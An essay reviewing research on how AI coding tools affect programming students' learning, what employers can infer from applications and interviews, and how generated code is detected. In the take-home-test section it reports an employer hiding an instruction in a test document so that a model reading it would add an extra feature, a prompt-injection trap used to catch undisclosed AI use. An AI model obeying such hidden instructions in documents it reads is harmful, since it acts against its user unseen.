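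Newer tools may well make the loss larger, because they leave the programmer less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a web game based on noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the agent users knew much less about their own programs. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), compared with 0.74 in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The students noticed this but still preferred the agent. One asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you".

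Balepur and colleagues also tested everyone's knowledge of web programming beforehand. Chatbot users who knew more built better games, but prior knowledge made no clear difference among agent users, so a teacher could not have told from their finished games who knew how to program. The students' answers to questions about their code still reflected what they knew.

This experiment tested how well people knew their own programs, which is not quite the same as learning to program, and it had no group working entirely without AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) made that comparison by having each of 35 participants write one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant, then look for errors that the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written themselves,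 and worked 20 per cent faster. Understanding suffered most among people who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task.

A more serious weakness is that Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the tasks. If those who worked by hand forgot faster, the gap might close within days. Bergh and Vassar tested this with 55 computing students in Sydney, who wrote three short C functions with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 per cent on the code, and the search group scored 69 per cent. On questions about the tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 41 per cent immediately afterwards and the search group 53 per cent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 per cent, so the gap neither closed nor clearly widened. About half of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85 per cent of the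 search group.

Two days is much shorter than a semester, and Bergh and Vassar asked the same questions both times, some about details of the particular programs. Longer experiments are rare. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a review of personalised AI help in computing courses in which most studies covered a single semester. Shen and Tamkin say that skills form over months or years, so their result is best taken as evidence about a first encounter with new material.

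Goedecke's further objection about the length of the task is that people who work faster also complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75 per cent as much from each one can catch up by doing a third more of them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gain in speed was too small for this. The people who had the AI write everything scored 39 per cent against 67, so they would need roughly 70 per cent more tasks to keep up, and their speed would have let them do at most about 30 per cent more. An engineer with a current agent might save far more time than that, and Goedecke could then be right. A student couldn't catch up this way, though, because a homework sheet has a fixed number of exercises.

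### Experiments with beginners

People learning a library already know how to program, so the results may not carry over to beginners. The evidence from introductory courses is more mixed, and some of it favours AI.

Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, studied 27 students on a C course. One section used ChatGPT for an exercise on functions while the other worked without it, and they swapped for an exercise on structures, which group related values together. Students using ChatGPT took about 8 minutes instead of 40 on the first exercise and 14 instead of 32 on the second. After each exercise, the students answered five questions about the concepts. The ChatGPT group did better on structures, though the difference was only just statistically significant, and there was no significant difference overall on functions.

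This is weak support for ChatGPT. Students had chosen their own sections, and the sections differed. On functions, the ChatGPT group did clearly better on only one question, about what functions are for, which 12 of them and nobody in the other group got right. But in a survey before the exercise, 92 per cent of the ChatGPT group had already shown a correct understanding of functions, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Swapping the tool between sections corrects for some differences between them, but not for one section knowing more about a particular topic. With so few students and questions, the result on structures could easily change in a repeat of the study.

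A much larger trial found no clear difference in learning. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes 275 students who spent 90 minutes on an exercise in adding up numbers in several parallel threads. They used ChatGPT, a tutor called Iris that gives hints but withholds full solutions, or only ordinary web resources. *Study Results*, a page by Iris' developers, reports average exercise scores of 72 per cent with ChatGPT, 58 with Iris and 30 without AI. All three groups had improved on the knowledge test afterwards, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance.

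With about 90 students in each group, a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found would almost certainly have shown up on a comparable test. One possible reason it didn't is that the students without AI did so badly. Their average of 30 per cent suggests that many of them never got a working program, so they made mistakes without managing to correct them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 22 of the 26 people without AI finished both tasks. If this explanation is right, students learn more by working without AI only when the exercise is within their reach. But the Munich researchers didn't test it, and their quality filters removed 177 of the original 452 participants, which may have made the groups less alike. The university's summary warns that unrestricted AI hides "less learning", but the test scores don't show that.

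An older experiment also found no loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learnt Python with or without a code generator. Those who had it wrote better programs during practice. On tests without it, the two groups showed no significant difference in overall correctness, both immediately and a week later. Those who had used the generator also felt more eager to continue programming. They gave mixed answers when asked whether using it felt like cheating.

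*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. When the final test allowed AI, students who had learnt with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. When the test didn't allow it, they scored 0.06 lower, with a plausible range from 0.36 lower to 0.24 higher, so learning with AI may have modestly hindered or helped them. Many of the studies did not control how, or even whether, students used AI, so the average covers quite different kinds of use.

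### What separates harmful use from harmless use

If finished answers hinder learning, a tutor that withholds them should help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared an unrestricted model with two tutors that could not give full solutions. One week later, 54 students attempted two new contest-style problems, and those who had used the AI Cosmos tutor had improved most, whether they had started out strong or weak. But they also improved more than students with the other restricted tutor, so the restriction alone does not explain their gains. In Munich, the students with the hint-only tutor learnt no more than those with ChatGPT, at least on a test the same day.

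AI explanations also have a mixed record. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested traces, which are step-by-step accounts of what a program does as it runs. The traces improved immediate results at Delft University of Technology, mostly on one topic, and made no overall difference at the University of Toronto.

The time students spend may matter as much as the kind of tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI improved learning when everyone had the same amount of time. Their 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use GPT-4o, the same model that Shen and Tamkin used, scored 7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, and 4 points higher a week later. They spent as long on the work as the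 other students, but spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing.

This experiment tested essay writing rather than programming, and only 9 per cent of the AI users had the AI simply do the work for them. The AI users' essays got better marks, but their advantage had gone when they wrote another essay without help a week later. By contrast, Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group remembered less than the other students, perhaps partly because they spent less time with the material: 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar link with time in Chinese schools.

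Overall, the evidence suggests that a model does little harm when a student still has to work something out and takes the time to do it, but can do a lot of harm when the student asks for an answer and moves on. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) cites a researcher, Sankaranarayanan, who saw both habits in beginners and compared the first to using a consultant and the second to hiring a contractor. Students who pass off generated homework to save time nearly always have the second habit. How much they lose is less certain, but it probably depends on whether they could have done the exercise themselves, because a student who would have made no progress in an hour hasn't missed much practice.

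### Whether disclosure would change learning

Disclosure alone would probably do little to improve learning. In all of these experiments the researchers knew who had access to a model, and participants had no reason to hide it, yet many of them still learnt less. Bergh and Vassar also asked students whom they considered the author of the code. Only 2 of the 29 with ChatGPT claimed sole authorship. The rest would have credited ChatGPT in some way, even though they could barely remember the code.

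Disclosure could still help indirectly if students expect somebody to follow up on it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments outside programming in which people who relied on an aid remembered less, but the loss almost vanished when they knew a memory test was coming. Shen and Tamkin's participants also knew about their quiz, but that didn't prevent a loss. They were paid a flat fee of 150 dollars and told to finish as fast as they could, and a student facing an exam that counts might be more careful.

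Teaching students how to ask AI for help may do more for their learning than requiring them to disclose that they used it. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a randomised trial on a compulsory first-year course in which brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning, although better prompts don't guarantee better programming. The form of the disclosure also matters, because a note saying "I used ChatGPT" doesn't show how a student used it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, that note would have been equally accurate from the people who scored 24 per cent and from those who scored 86. A teacher would have to see what they had asked to know which of them needed help.

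## What employers can still infer from code, applications and interviews

Employers have much the same problem as teachers, but with less evidence. Staff at Purdue could compare thirteen assignments with three exams, whereas an employer may see one program and talk to its supposed author for an hour. Most applicants are also strangers, so the employer has to rely heavily on what they send in.

### Why a signal has to cost something

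In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published the standard account of how job applicants signal their ability. Applicants know how able they are but employers don't, so an applicant can try to persuade an employer by doing something visible that takes time, effort or money, such as earning a degree or writing an impressive program. In Spence's model, this separates able applicants from less able ones only if the less able need more time, effort or money to do it.

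Suppose an impressive program improves an applicant's prospects enough to justify 20 hours of work. A skilled programmer can write it in 10 hours, and an unskilled one would need 60. Only the skilled programmer writes it, so the employer can tell them apart even if nobody ever runs the program. If a model lets both produce it in an hour, both will send one and the employer learns nothing about who is skilled. If the skilled programmer needed one hour but the unskilled one still needed 60, the program would still separate them, because the unskilled programmer still wouldn't write it.

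Real tests separate skilled from unskilled applicants imperfectly. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and half of them are skilled. On a take-home test, 90 per cent of the skilled applicants pass and so do 30 per cent of the unskilled. Of the 120 who pass, 90 are skilled, so an applicant who passes has a 75 per cent chance of being skilled. If AI lifts the unskilled pass rate to 85 per cent, 175 people pass and that chance falls to about 51 per cent, barely better than picking an applicant at random. The likelihood ratio of a pass (the skilled pass rate divided by the unskilled pass rate) falls from 3 to about 1.06. An employer who interviews everyone who passes now has 55 extra interviews, all with unskilled applicants.

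The employer could set a harder test. If 60 per cent of the skilled and 20 per cent of the unskilled passed it with AI's help, an applicant who passed would again have a 75 per cent chance of being skilled. But the employer would turn away 40 skilled applicants instead of 10.

### Proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com

The most detailed evidence of a signal losing its value comes from written applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 2.7 million applications made between January 2021 and July 2024 for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for one-off tasks. The jobs had budgets of 30 to 250 dollars. Each application contained a price and a written proposal, which averaged 89 words before ChatGPT. The study measures these proposals and doesn't examine anyone's code.

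Proposals mattered because employers had little else to read. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

The researchers scored each proposal by having a language model answer nine questions about it, such as whether the applicant had read the job description and understood the purpose of the task. The five questions about the particular job counted double, and a proposal got nothing for them if it was almost identical to another by the same person. Scores ran from 0 to 18. The researchers measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and their application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Employers never see this time. The measure is crude, and about 30 per cent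 of applications had no usable time.

Before ChatGPT, an individual freelancer's proposals scored higher when they spent longer writing them. Employers preferred higher-scoring proposals, and the freelancers who sent them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. These patterns had mostly disappeared by 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
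| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

For the later period, the last row is based on only 1,659 hired freelancers, but that sample is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one. Proposals from the site's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, and those that people spent longer on scored lower.

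The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted a five-star result almost as well as it had before, but employers could no longer tell from the text how much effort the freelancer had made.

Galdin and Silbert then used the data from before ChatGPT to simulate the same market with prices but no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs and had to charge more, so they lost work to cheaper freelancers when they had no proposal to justify the price. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

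These figures estimate what would happen if proposals became worthless, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. The researchers also had no test of ability, so they inferred it from the prices people asked and the time they spent applying, assuming that able people find it easier to write a good proposal. The direction of the result is more certain than the figures of 19 and 14.

### What happened to people who wrote their own letters

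*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on Freelancer.com, from three months before the site launched its AI writing tool to five months after. The site launched the tool without warning on 19 April 2023, only for subscribers to its more expensive plans, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

Using the tool raised the overlap in wording between a cover letter and the job description by about 1.3 standard deviations. The increase was largest for people who had previously tailored their letters least. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52 per cent, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. Employers who had recently hired in the same field gave the letters less weight than inexperienced employers did.

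Careful cover letters became less strongly linked to callbacks, even when people wrote them without the AI tool. Reading the job description and writing a careful letter did less to improve a freelancer's chances, because the employer could not tell that letter from a generated one. Passing off generated letters as one's own therefore harms honest applicants even when no employer hires the wrong person.

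Employers gave more weight to freelancers' records instead. The correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, rose by 22 per cent. A record of completed jobs is hard to fake, but someone applying for their first job doesn't have one. Such records may also be a poor replacement for proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else visible on a freelancer's profile accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability that proposals had revealed.

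Cui and colleagues found no change in wages, total hiring or the share of jobs that freelancers completed. This suggests the damage in the first five months was modest, but it doesn't contradict the simulation, which removed the signal completely.

### When the employer knows about the AI

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested whether disclosure solves the problem by letting employers allow for an applicant's use of AI. People who had worked in either data science or management consulting wrote pitches for two jobs, one in their own field and one in the field they didn't know, first without ChatGPT and then with it. People with hiring experience then estimated how likely it was that each writer had done the job before. The researchers ran a parallel experiment with entrepreneurs and investors, and collected 6,440 judgements in all.

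Evaluators made errors 4 to 9 per cent larger on pitches prepared with ChatGPT, even though they knew which pitches those were. They also became more willing to pay for a background check or other outside evidence.

The paper's model explains why knowing isn't enough. It treats the quality of a pitch as a sum:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

Some people get more out of AI than others, and the employer doesn't know who, so the employer can't subtract the boost as it could if everyone got the same one. In the example values that Cowgill and colleagues use for one of their graphs, a pitch without AI accounts for half of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share falls to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise. It rises above half only if experts get a clearly bigger boost than novices, with a correlation between boost and expertise of more than about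 0.44.

Novices gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts in the experiment as a whole, though this could be chance. Among applicants from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more, and evaluators judged applicants more accurately when the applicants had ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT let people who knew the subject write about it in good English, while people who didn't know it had less idea what to ask for. A ban on AI might therefore hide the skill of applicants from these countries.

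*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. When recruiters learnt that some applicants had used language models, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This adds a reason for applicants to disclose that they didn't use AI, although those who did use it can claim the same.

### Coding interviews

In a live coding interview, the applicant solves a problem while the interviewer watches or listens. This should be harder to fake than a cover letter, but many of these interviews are now remote. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How GenAI is reshaping tech hiring* describes an early experiment by interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews. The company held 32 audio-only interviews in which applicants were told to use ChatGPT without telling the interviewer. No interviewer reported noticing, and 81 per cent of the applicants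 said they hadn't worried about getting caught. ChatGPT did very well on questions whose solutions were already online. The lack of video gave interviewers little chance of spotting its use, but the models of that time were also much weaker than today's.

Nobody knows how common unauthorised AI use is among job candidates, and the available figures measure different things. Woven, a company that runs programming tests for employers, told The Pragmatic Engineer that it caught between 7 and 25 per cent of candidates using AI where the employer had banned it, and that it almost certainly missed some. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) cites a survey by the Institute of Student Employers in which 92 per cent of employers had suspected or confirmed some kind of misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised AI use. That figure is a share of employers, so a firm with thousands of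 applicants is included even if it suspected only one of them.

A more precise-looking figure comes from Fabric, which sells automated interviews with built-in cheating detection. Vijayvergiya (2026), in *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026*, reports that Fabric's software flagged 38.5 per cent of candidates across 19,368 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026. Nobody checked how many of those candidates had cheated. The software flags anyone whose estimated probability of cheating is above 40 per cent, so the total can include people who, by its own estimate, probably did not cheat. SocialTalent's *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells* advises readers to treat the numbers as a vendor's own account, since no outsider has audited them.

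The real cheating rate can't be calculated from the flags either. Vijayvergiya says that Fabric catches 85 per cent of cheating but gives no false positive rate for it. If the software never flagged an honest candidate, about 45 per cent of candidates cheated. If it flagged 20 per cent of honest candidates, about 28 per cent cheated, and if it flagged 30 per cent, about 15 per cent did.

The report also says that 61 per cent of flagged candidates reached Fabric's pass mark, and presents this as proof that cheating works. But it advises employers to be suspicious of a perfect solution typed without hesitation. Software that followed this advice would flag some of the best honest candidates, and their passes would be counted as successful cheating.

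Hesitation can also count against people, since some interviewers suspect that a silent candidate is waiting for a chatbot. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) reviews experiments in which people who had to program in front of an observer were more stressed and performed worse. A nervous candidate who stops to think may therefore look dishonest.

### Take-home tests

Nobody watches a take-home test, so employers depend on applicants to say what help they had. *Tech hiring* (Gergely, 2025) describes a test set by Herval Freire, head of engineering at a start-up called maestro.dev, after about 20 live interviews in which he believed every candidate had cheated. He told candidates he would prefer them not to use AI but would accept it if they said where they had used it. He also hid a request for an extra feature in the test document, where a person would probably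 never see it but a model would follow it. Only four of about 20 promising candidates finished, and all four programs included the extra feature. Three of the four said they hadn't used AI. Four people are too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows that some applicants don't disclose AI use even when they are allowed to use it.

Employers can also allow AI and make the task so hard that people still have to contribute. Anthropic did this with its take-home test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster, although it usually bans AI in such tests. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume says he spent two weeks designing the task, which gave applicants four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took it over a year and a half.

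By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better if they had given the whole task to Claude. The newer Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found the point where that model began to struggle, made it the new test's starting point and cut the time limit to two hours. Some months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any person had achieved in two hours, and that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

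Colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and he wanted applicants to show what they could add when they had AI, as they would at work. Others suggested passing only people who did much better than Claude alone. But applicants usually spent half of the two hours understanding the problem. Claude would be far ahead by then, and their best strategy might have been to watch it work.

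He then adapted a difficult problem from his own work, and Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. He finally used puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed them. These puzzles look much less like the job, but he writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have."

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that these tests identify good engineers. The first person to get an outstanding score went on to fix a bug that was blocking a launch, and scores on the new puzzles match the quality of applicants' earlier work. But the company presumably hired few low scorers, so it can't tell how well they would have done in the job.

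The original test also helped people with little on their CVs. Anthropic hired several of the team's best engineers straight from university because of their test scores. Such candidates lose most when a test stops working. Recruiters overwhelmed by generated applications told Woven they were falling back on well-known universities and employers to decide whom to consider.

A small company can't easily copy Hume's approach, which takes weeks of an expert's time and has to be redone when a better model comes out. He tested the puzzles against Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote that he was curious how long they would last. In October 2026, Cawley reported in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that an Anthropic hiring manager had stopped giving them because Claude was better at them.

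### Public portfolios

A portfolio is a collection of programs an applicant has published, often on a site such as GitHub. Lawton (2026), in *The future of labor signaling*, names open-source contributions and degrees from sought-after universities as classic signals in Spence's sense. A useful contribution might take a good programmer a few evenings and a poor one several months.

There is much less evidence about portfolios than about proposals, but the finished code in them has probably lost even more of its value as a sign of skill than take-home tests have. Applicants choose the task, have unlimited time and need to show only what worked. Someone with a coding agent could fill a portfolio over a weekend.

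The parts of a portfolio that involve other people should be more reliable evidence of skill than the rest. For example, an author may have spent three years fixing faults that users reported, or a maintainer may have questioned a contributor closely before accepting a change. The shift towards reputation scores on Freelancer.com suggests that employers value this kind of record. The evidence is still indirect, because a maintainer who accepts a commit has judged that the code is good enough for the project, and may not know whether the contributor could write it again.

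Employers could also give more weight to code written before ChatGPT was released, but that would favour people who were already programming in 2022 over new graduates, who have no such code and can't change that.

For most applicants, a portfolio may now be most useful as a starting point for interview questions. An interviewer can ask why the applicant chose one design over another, or what they would change, to test knowledge that the code no longer proves.

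### Meeting candidates in person

Romaniuk cites a well-known analysis that ranked structured interviews and work samples among the best predictors of job performance. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers agree beforehand how to mark the answers. A work sample is a task taken from the job. Later researchers found that the analysis had overcorrected for the fact that firms only see how the people they hired perform. They revised the estimates substantially, though structured interviews still rank highly. Much of this evidence predates coding models, and a work sample can only predict someone's performance if that person did the work.

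An in-person interview is the most direct way to make sure candidates are answering without AI. Gergely describes a fully remote company of about 1,000 people that dismissed a senior data engineer after two weeks. The engineer had claimed years of experience with a tool the team used but couldn't discuss it, and admitted to lying on the CV and using AI to get through the remote interviews. The company then began considering an in-person final round. Over the next two weeks, its interviewers judged that 5 of 50 applicants were almost definitely using AI.

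A director at one company expected travel and accommodation to cost $1,500 to $2,000 per in-person interview. Bringing in five finalists would cost $7,500 to $10,000, so in-person interviews only make sense late in the process, after weak candidates have taken up a lot of interviewers' time. They also favour people who live nearby and rule out some who can't travel. The director thought the company might waive the trip for candidates recommended by a current employee, as four out of five recent hires had been. That would save money but make it harder for candidates who don't know anyone at the company to get hired.

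Interviewing in person stops applicants from getting secret help, but it doesn't fix the other faults of coding interviews. Applicants can still memorise common puzzles, and they still have to program while someone watches.

### Asking about submitted work

Follow-up questions can show whether applicants understand the code they submit, and they cost far less than flying applicants in for an interview. Freire asked one applicant to change the colour of a button in a two-file program the applicant had supposedly written, but the applicant couldn't find the button. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), the software engineer Brian Jenney recalls interviews in which candidates could use any AI tool. About 20 per cent couldn't explain how their own working solutions worked, including one who didn't know what the first line did.

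An experiment by Balepur and colleagues is better evidence for this approach than one interviewer's recollection. In it, questions about the code revealed knowledge that the finished games did not show. Universities are trying spoken examinations of students' code for the same reason.

The earlier example gives an idea of how much the questions might help. When AI lets 85 per cent of unskilled applicants pass the test, 90 skilled and 85 unskilled people remain. Suppose 95 per cent of the skilled and half of the unskilled can then explain their programs. That would leave about 86 skilled and 43 unskilled people, and the chance that any one of them is skilled would rise from 51 to 67 per cent. Both rates are invented, and the rate for unskilled applicants would rise as they learnt to have a model explain the code to them before the interview. A small change to the program is probably harder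 to rehearse for than an explanation.

Questions can be unfair as well. Some good programmers explain themselves badly under pressure or in a second language, and an interviewer who makes up questions on the spot may go easier on some applicants than on others. Agreeing on questions and marking standards beforehand, as in a structured interview, would reduce that inconsistency. In a remote interview, the applicant may also be getting help with the answers.

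### Paid trials

Letting applicants do the job may be the best way to find out whether they can. Some fully remote companies pay applicants to work for a week before deciding whether to hire them, and Gergely notes that these companies seem unaffected by the trouble AI has caused others. Galdin and Silbert also suggest that employers use short initial contracts to learn about ability when applications no longer reveal it.

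A trial is a long work sample, so there is reason to expect it to predict performance well, but the companies' apparent success isn't much evidence without a record of how their recruits turned out. Freire is doubtful because he thinks someone could produce passable code for a week or even a month and get stuck only on a problem the AI couldn't fix. His argument has become stronger as the tools have improved, because such problems are now less common. However, the data engineer at the remote company lasted only two weeks, and a conversation confirmed a manager's suspicions.

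For each trial, the company must also pay a week's wages and give up some of its engineers' time, so it can run only a few. Applicants who already have a job must use their holiday or resign without knowing whether they will be hired, and people who care for children or relatives may not be able to take part. An unemployed applicant might welcome the money.

### Interviews that permit AI

The drawback of banning AI from an interview is that most programmers now use it at work. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) cites a statement by Google's chief executive that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The share was 50 per cent the previous autumn. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, argues that employers who expect engineers to work with AI should test how well they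 do it. On this view, a candidate who does poorly without AI may still be good at the job.

Employers are divided over whether to allow AI in hiring tests. Around two years after ChatGPT came out, fewer than 5 per cent of Woven's customers allowed it. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, another company that sells interview software, 34 per cent of hiring managers said they didn't allow it, according to Demir. Opinion has clearly moved towards allowing it, but we can't tell exactly how far, because the two companies asked different people different questions. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) also found technology companies split over coding tests.

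Google has planned a trial for the second half of 2026 in which candidates for junior and mid-level jobs on some American teams will use Gemini, its AI model. They will look for faults in an existing program and try to make it faster. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* reports that interviewers will assess how candidates write prompts, check the output and debug. Because Google chooses the assistant, nobody gains an advantage by paying for a better one, though people who already know Gemini may do better.

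The trading firm Jane Street has changed its interviews less. In *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, from November 2026, the firm says it has begun trying out new rounds with less coding for students and recent graduates. These cover software design, checking whether code is correct and using language models to produce it. Most rounds still take place without AI. The firm says candidates don't need much experience with these tools, and that it can recognise good instincts for building software without them.

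An interview that allows AI looks more like the job, but it may not separate good candidates from bad ones. Even if the test with pass rates of 90 and 85 per cent copied the working day perfectly, it would give the employer almost no basis for choosing between candidates. Hume's puzzles seem to separate people well, though they look nothing like the working day. One director told The Pragmatic Engineer that allowing AI makes an interview much easier but not much more realistic, because interview problems must be short and require little background, and AI handles that kind of problem best.

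An interview round without AI can directly test debugging, a skill engineers still need even if they will rarely work without AI. Someone at Google has to approve the 75 per cent of code that AI generates there, which means understanding it and noticing what is wrong with it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who had learnt with AI fell furthest behind in debugging.

Only an interview that allows AI can show whether candidates know when to trust a model, how to divide up a large task and how to check code they haven't written. It does so only if interviewers grade those skills and give little weight to whether the finished program runs. Google and Jane Street both plan to move toward this kind of interview. To find out whether rounds with or without AI are more useful, an employer could give candidates both, hire some who did well only with AI and some who did well only without it,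 and compare their work a year later.

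## Telling generated code from human code by reading it

People who suspect undisclosed AI use often have only the finished program as evidence. Many use software that estimates whether AI wrote the code. Some of these tools do well on the kind of code their makers tested them on, but they often fail on other code, commonly by flagging human work as AI-generated.

### Why code gives away less than prose

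Someone writing a sentence chooses nearly every word. A programmer has less freedom, because the rules of the language fix many of the tokens. In Python, a loop over a list has to start with "for", then a name, "in", the list and a colon. The programmer chooses the name, and perhaps whether to use a loop at all.

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) notes that syntax shrinks the differences that text detectors look for. Programmers can still choose names, comments, layout, the order of steps and which ready-made functions to use, but in homework the teacher may specify the function's name and the layout. Two people sorting a list of records by date could easily write the same line independently.

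### Matching code against other code

The oldest tools check only whether one program resembles another, not who wrote it. MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), a free service hosted at Stanford University, has helped teachers find copied homework since the 1990s.

MOSS first removes details that don't matter, such as spaces, and cuts the rest into overlapping fragments of equal length. With five-character fragments, "whiletrue" gives "while", "hilet", "iletr", "letru" and "etrue". It turns each fragment into a number, slides a window along the list of numbers and keeps the smallest in each window as a fingerprint of the program. Because it always keeps the smallest number, two programs that share a long enough stretch of code must have a fingerprint in common. With five-character fragments and windows of four, that stretch is eight characters. In practice the fragments are longer, so that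 common phrases don't match.

The teacher gets a list of pairs of similar files with the matching passages marked, and can compare each pair side by side and judge. None of the other methods gives a teacher anything as easy to check.

MOSS can only find a match if it has both programs. When a student copies from a classmate, the original is among the submissions, but a student who asks a chatbot may get a program that nobody else has. MOSS can also be set to ignore fragments that appear in many submissions, on the assumption that the teacher supplied them. If thirty students paste in the same generated passage, that setting may hide it.

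Teachers can partly get around this by asking a few models to do the homework and adding the answers to the students' submissions. *Same Same But Different* (2025), which is mainly about students who disguise copied code, reports that GPT-4's programs resembled each other more than human programs did, which supports this approach. Purdue's staff used AI-generated answers in a related way when they built Argus.

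But a match with a sample answer is weaker evidence than a match with a classmate. Two long, odd programs rarely match by chance, but a short exercise, such as the Dutch course's basic arithmetic, may have only a few sensible answers, and a model will usually give one of them. A course that has kept its submissions from before ChatGPT could also compare those with the sample answers, to see how much resemblance to expect from students who had no chatbot.

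### Measuring how predictable the code is

A language model can use its next-token probabilities to score a text that somebody else wrote. Some detectors use this on the theory that models write what models find likely, while people are more surprising. The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens x₁ to x_T:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token, given all the tokens before it. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. This kind of detector flags text with low perplexity.

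An invented example shows how syntax affects perplexity. Suppose the scoring model assigns a probability of 1/4 to each free choice by an AI writer and 1/8 to each free choice by a person, and predicts every token forced by syntax with certainty. In prose where 80 per cent of tokens are free, the AI text has a perplexity of 3.0 and the human text 5.3. In code where only 25 per cent are free, the figures are 1.4 and 1.7. Most of the gap disappears, even though the writers' free choices differ as much as before.

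Detectors based on how predictable code is did about as well as chance in a recent test. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 2,541 human files and 11,773 files written or altered by current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Given one randomly chosen file of each kind, a useful detector should nearly always score the AI file higher, and guessing would do so half the time. The six detectors averaged between 47.5 and 51.8 per cent. When the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of human files, every detector caught less than 1 per cent of the AI files on average.

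On whole programs generated from a description, the well-known method Fast-DetectGPT scored under 40 per cent, worse than a coin toss. It rated the human files as more predictable than the AI ones, plausibly because the human files came from public repositories, and models are trained on that kind of code. Training data probably includes less student homework, so the method might not do quite as badly in a classroom, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

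Xu and colleagues got much better results by changing the question from how predictable a token is to whom it is more predictable for. They made two copies of a small code model, trained one further on AI-written files and the other on human-written files, and scored each token like this:

score = log p(token, by the AI-trained copy) − log p(token, by the human-trained copy)

This is the likelihood ratio again, on a logarithmic scale and calculated for each token. A forced token is likely under both copies, so it adds almost nothing. When the researchers compared the AI-trained copy with the original model, they caught 19 per cent of the AI files while flagging 1 per cent of the human ones. Comparing the AI-trained copy with the human-trained copy instead raised the share of AI files caught to 47 per cent.

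### Training a classifier on examples

That method already depends on labelled examples of both kinds of code. A trained classifier relies on them entirely, learning from them which features matter.

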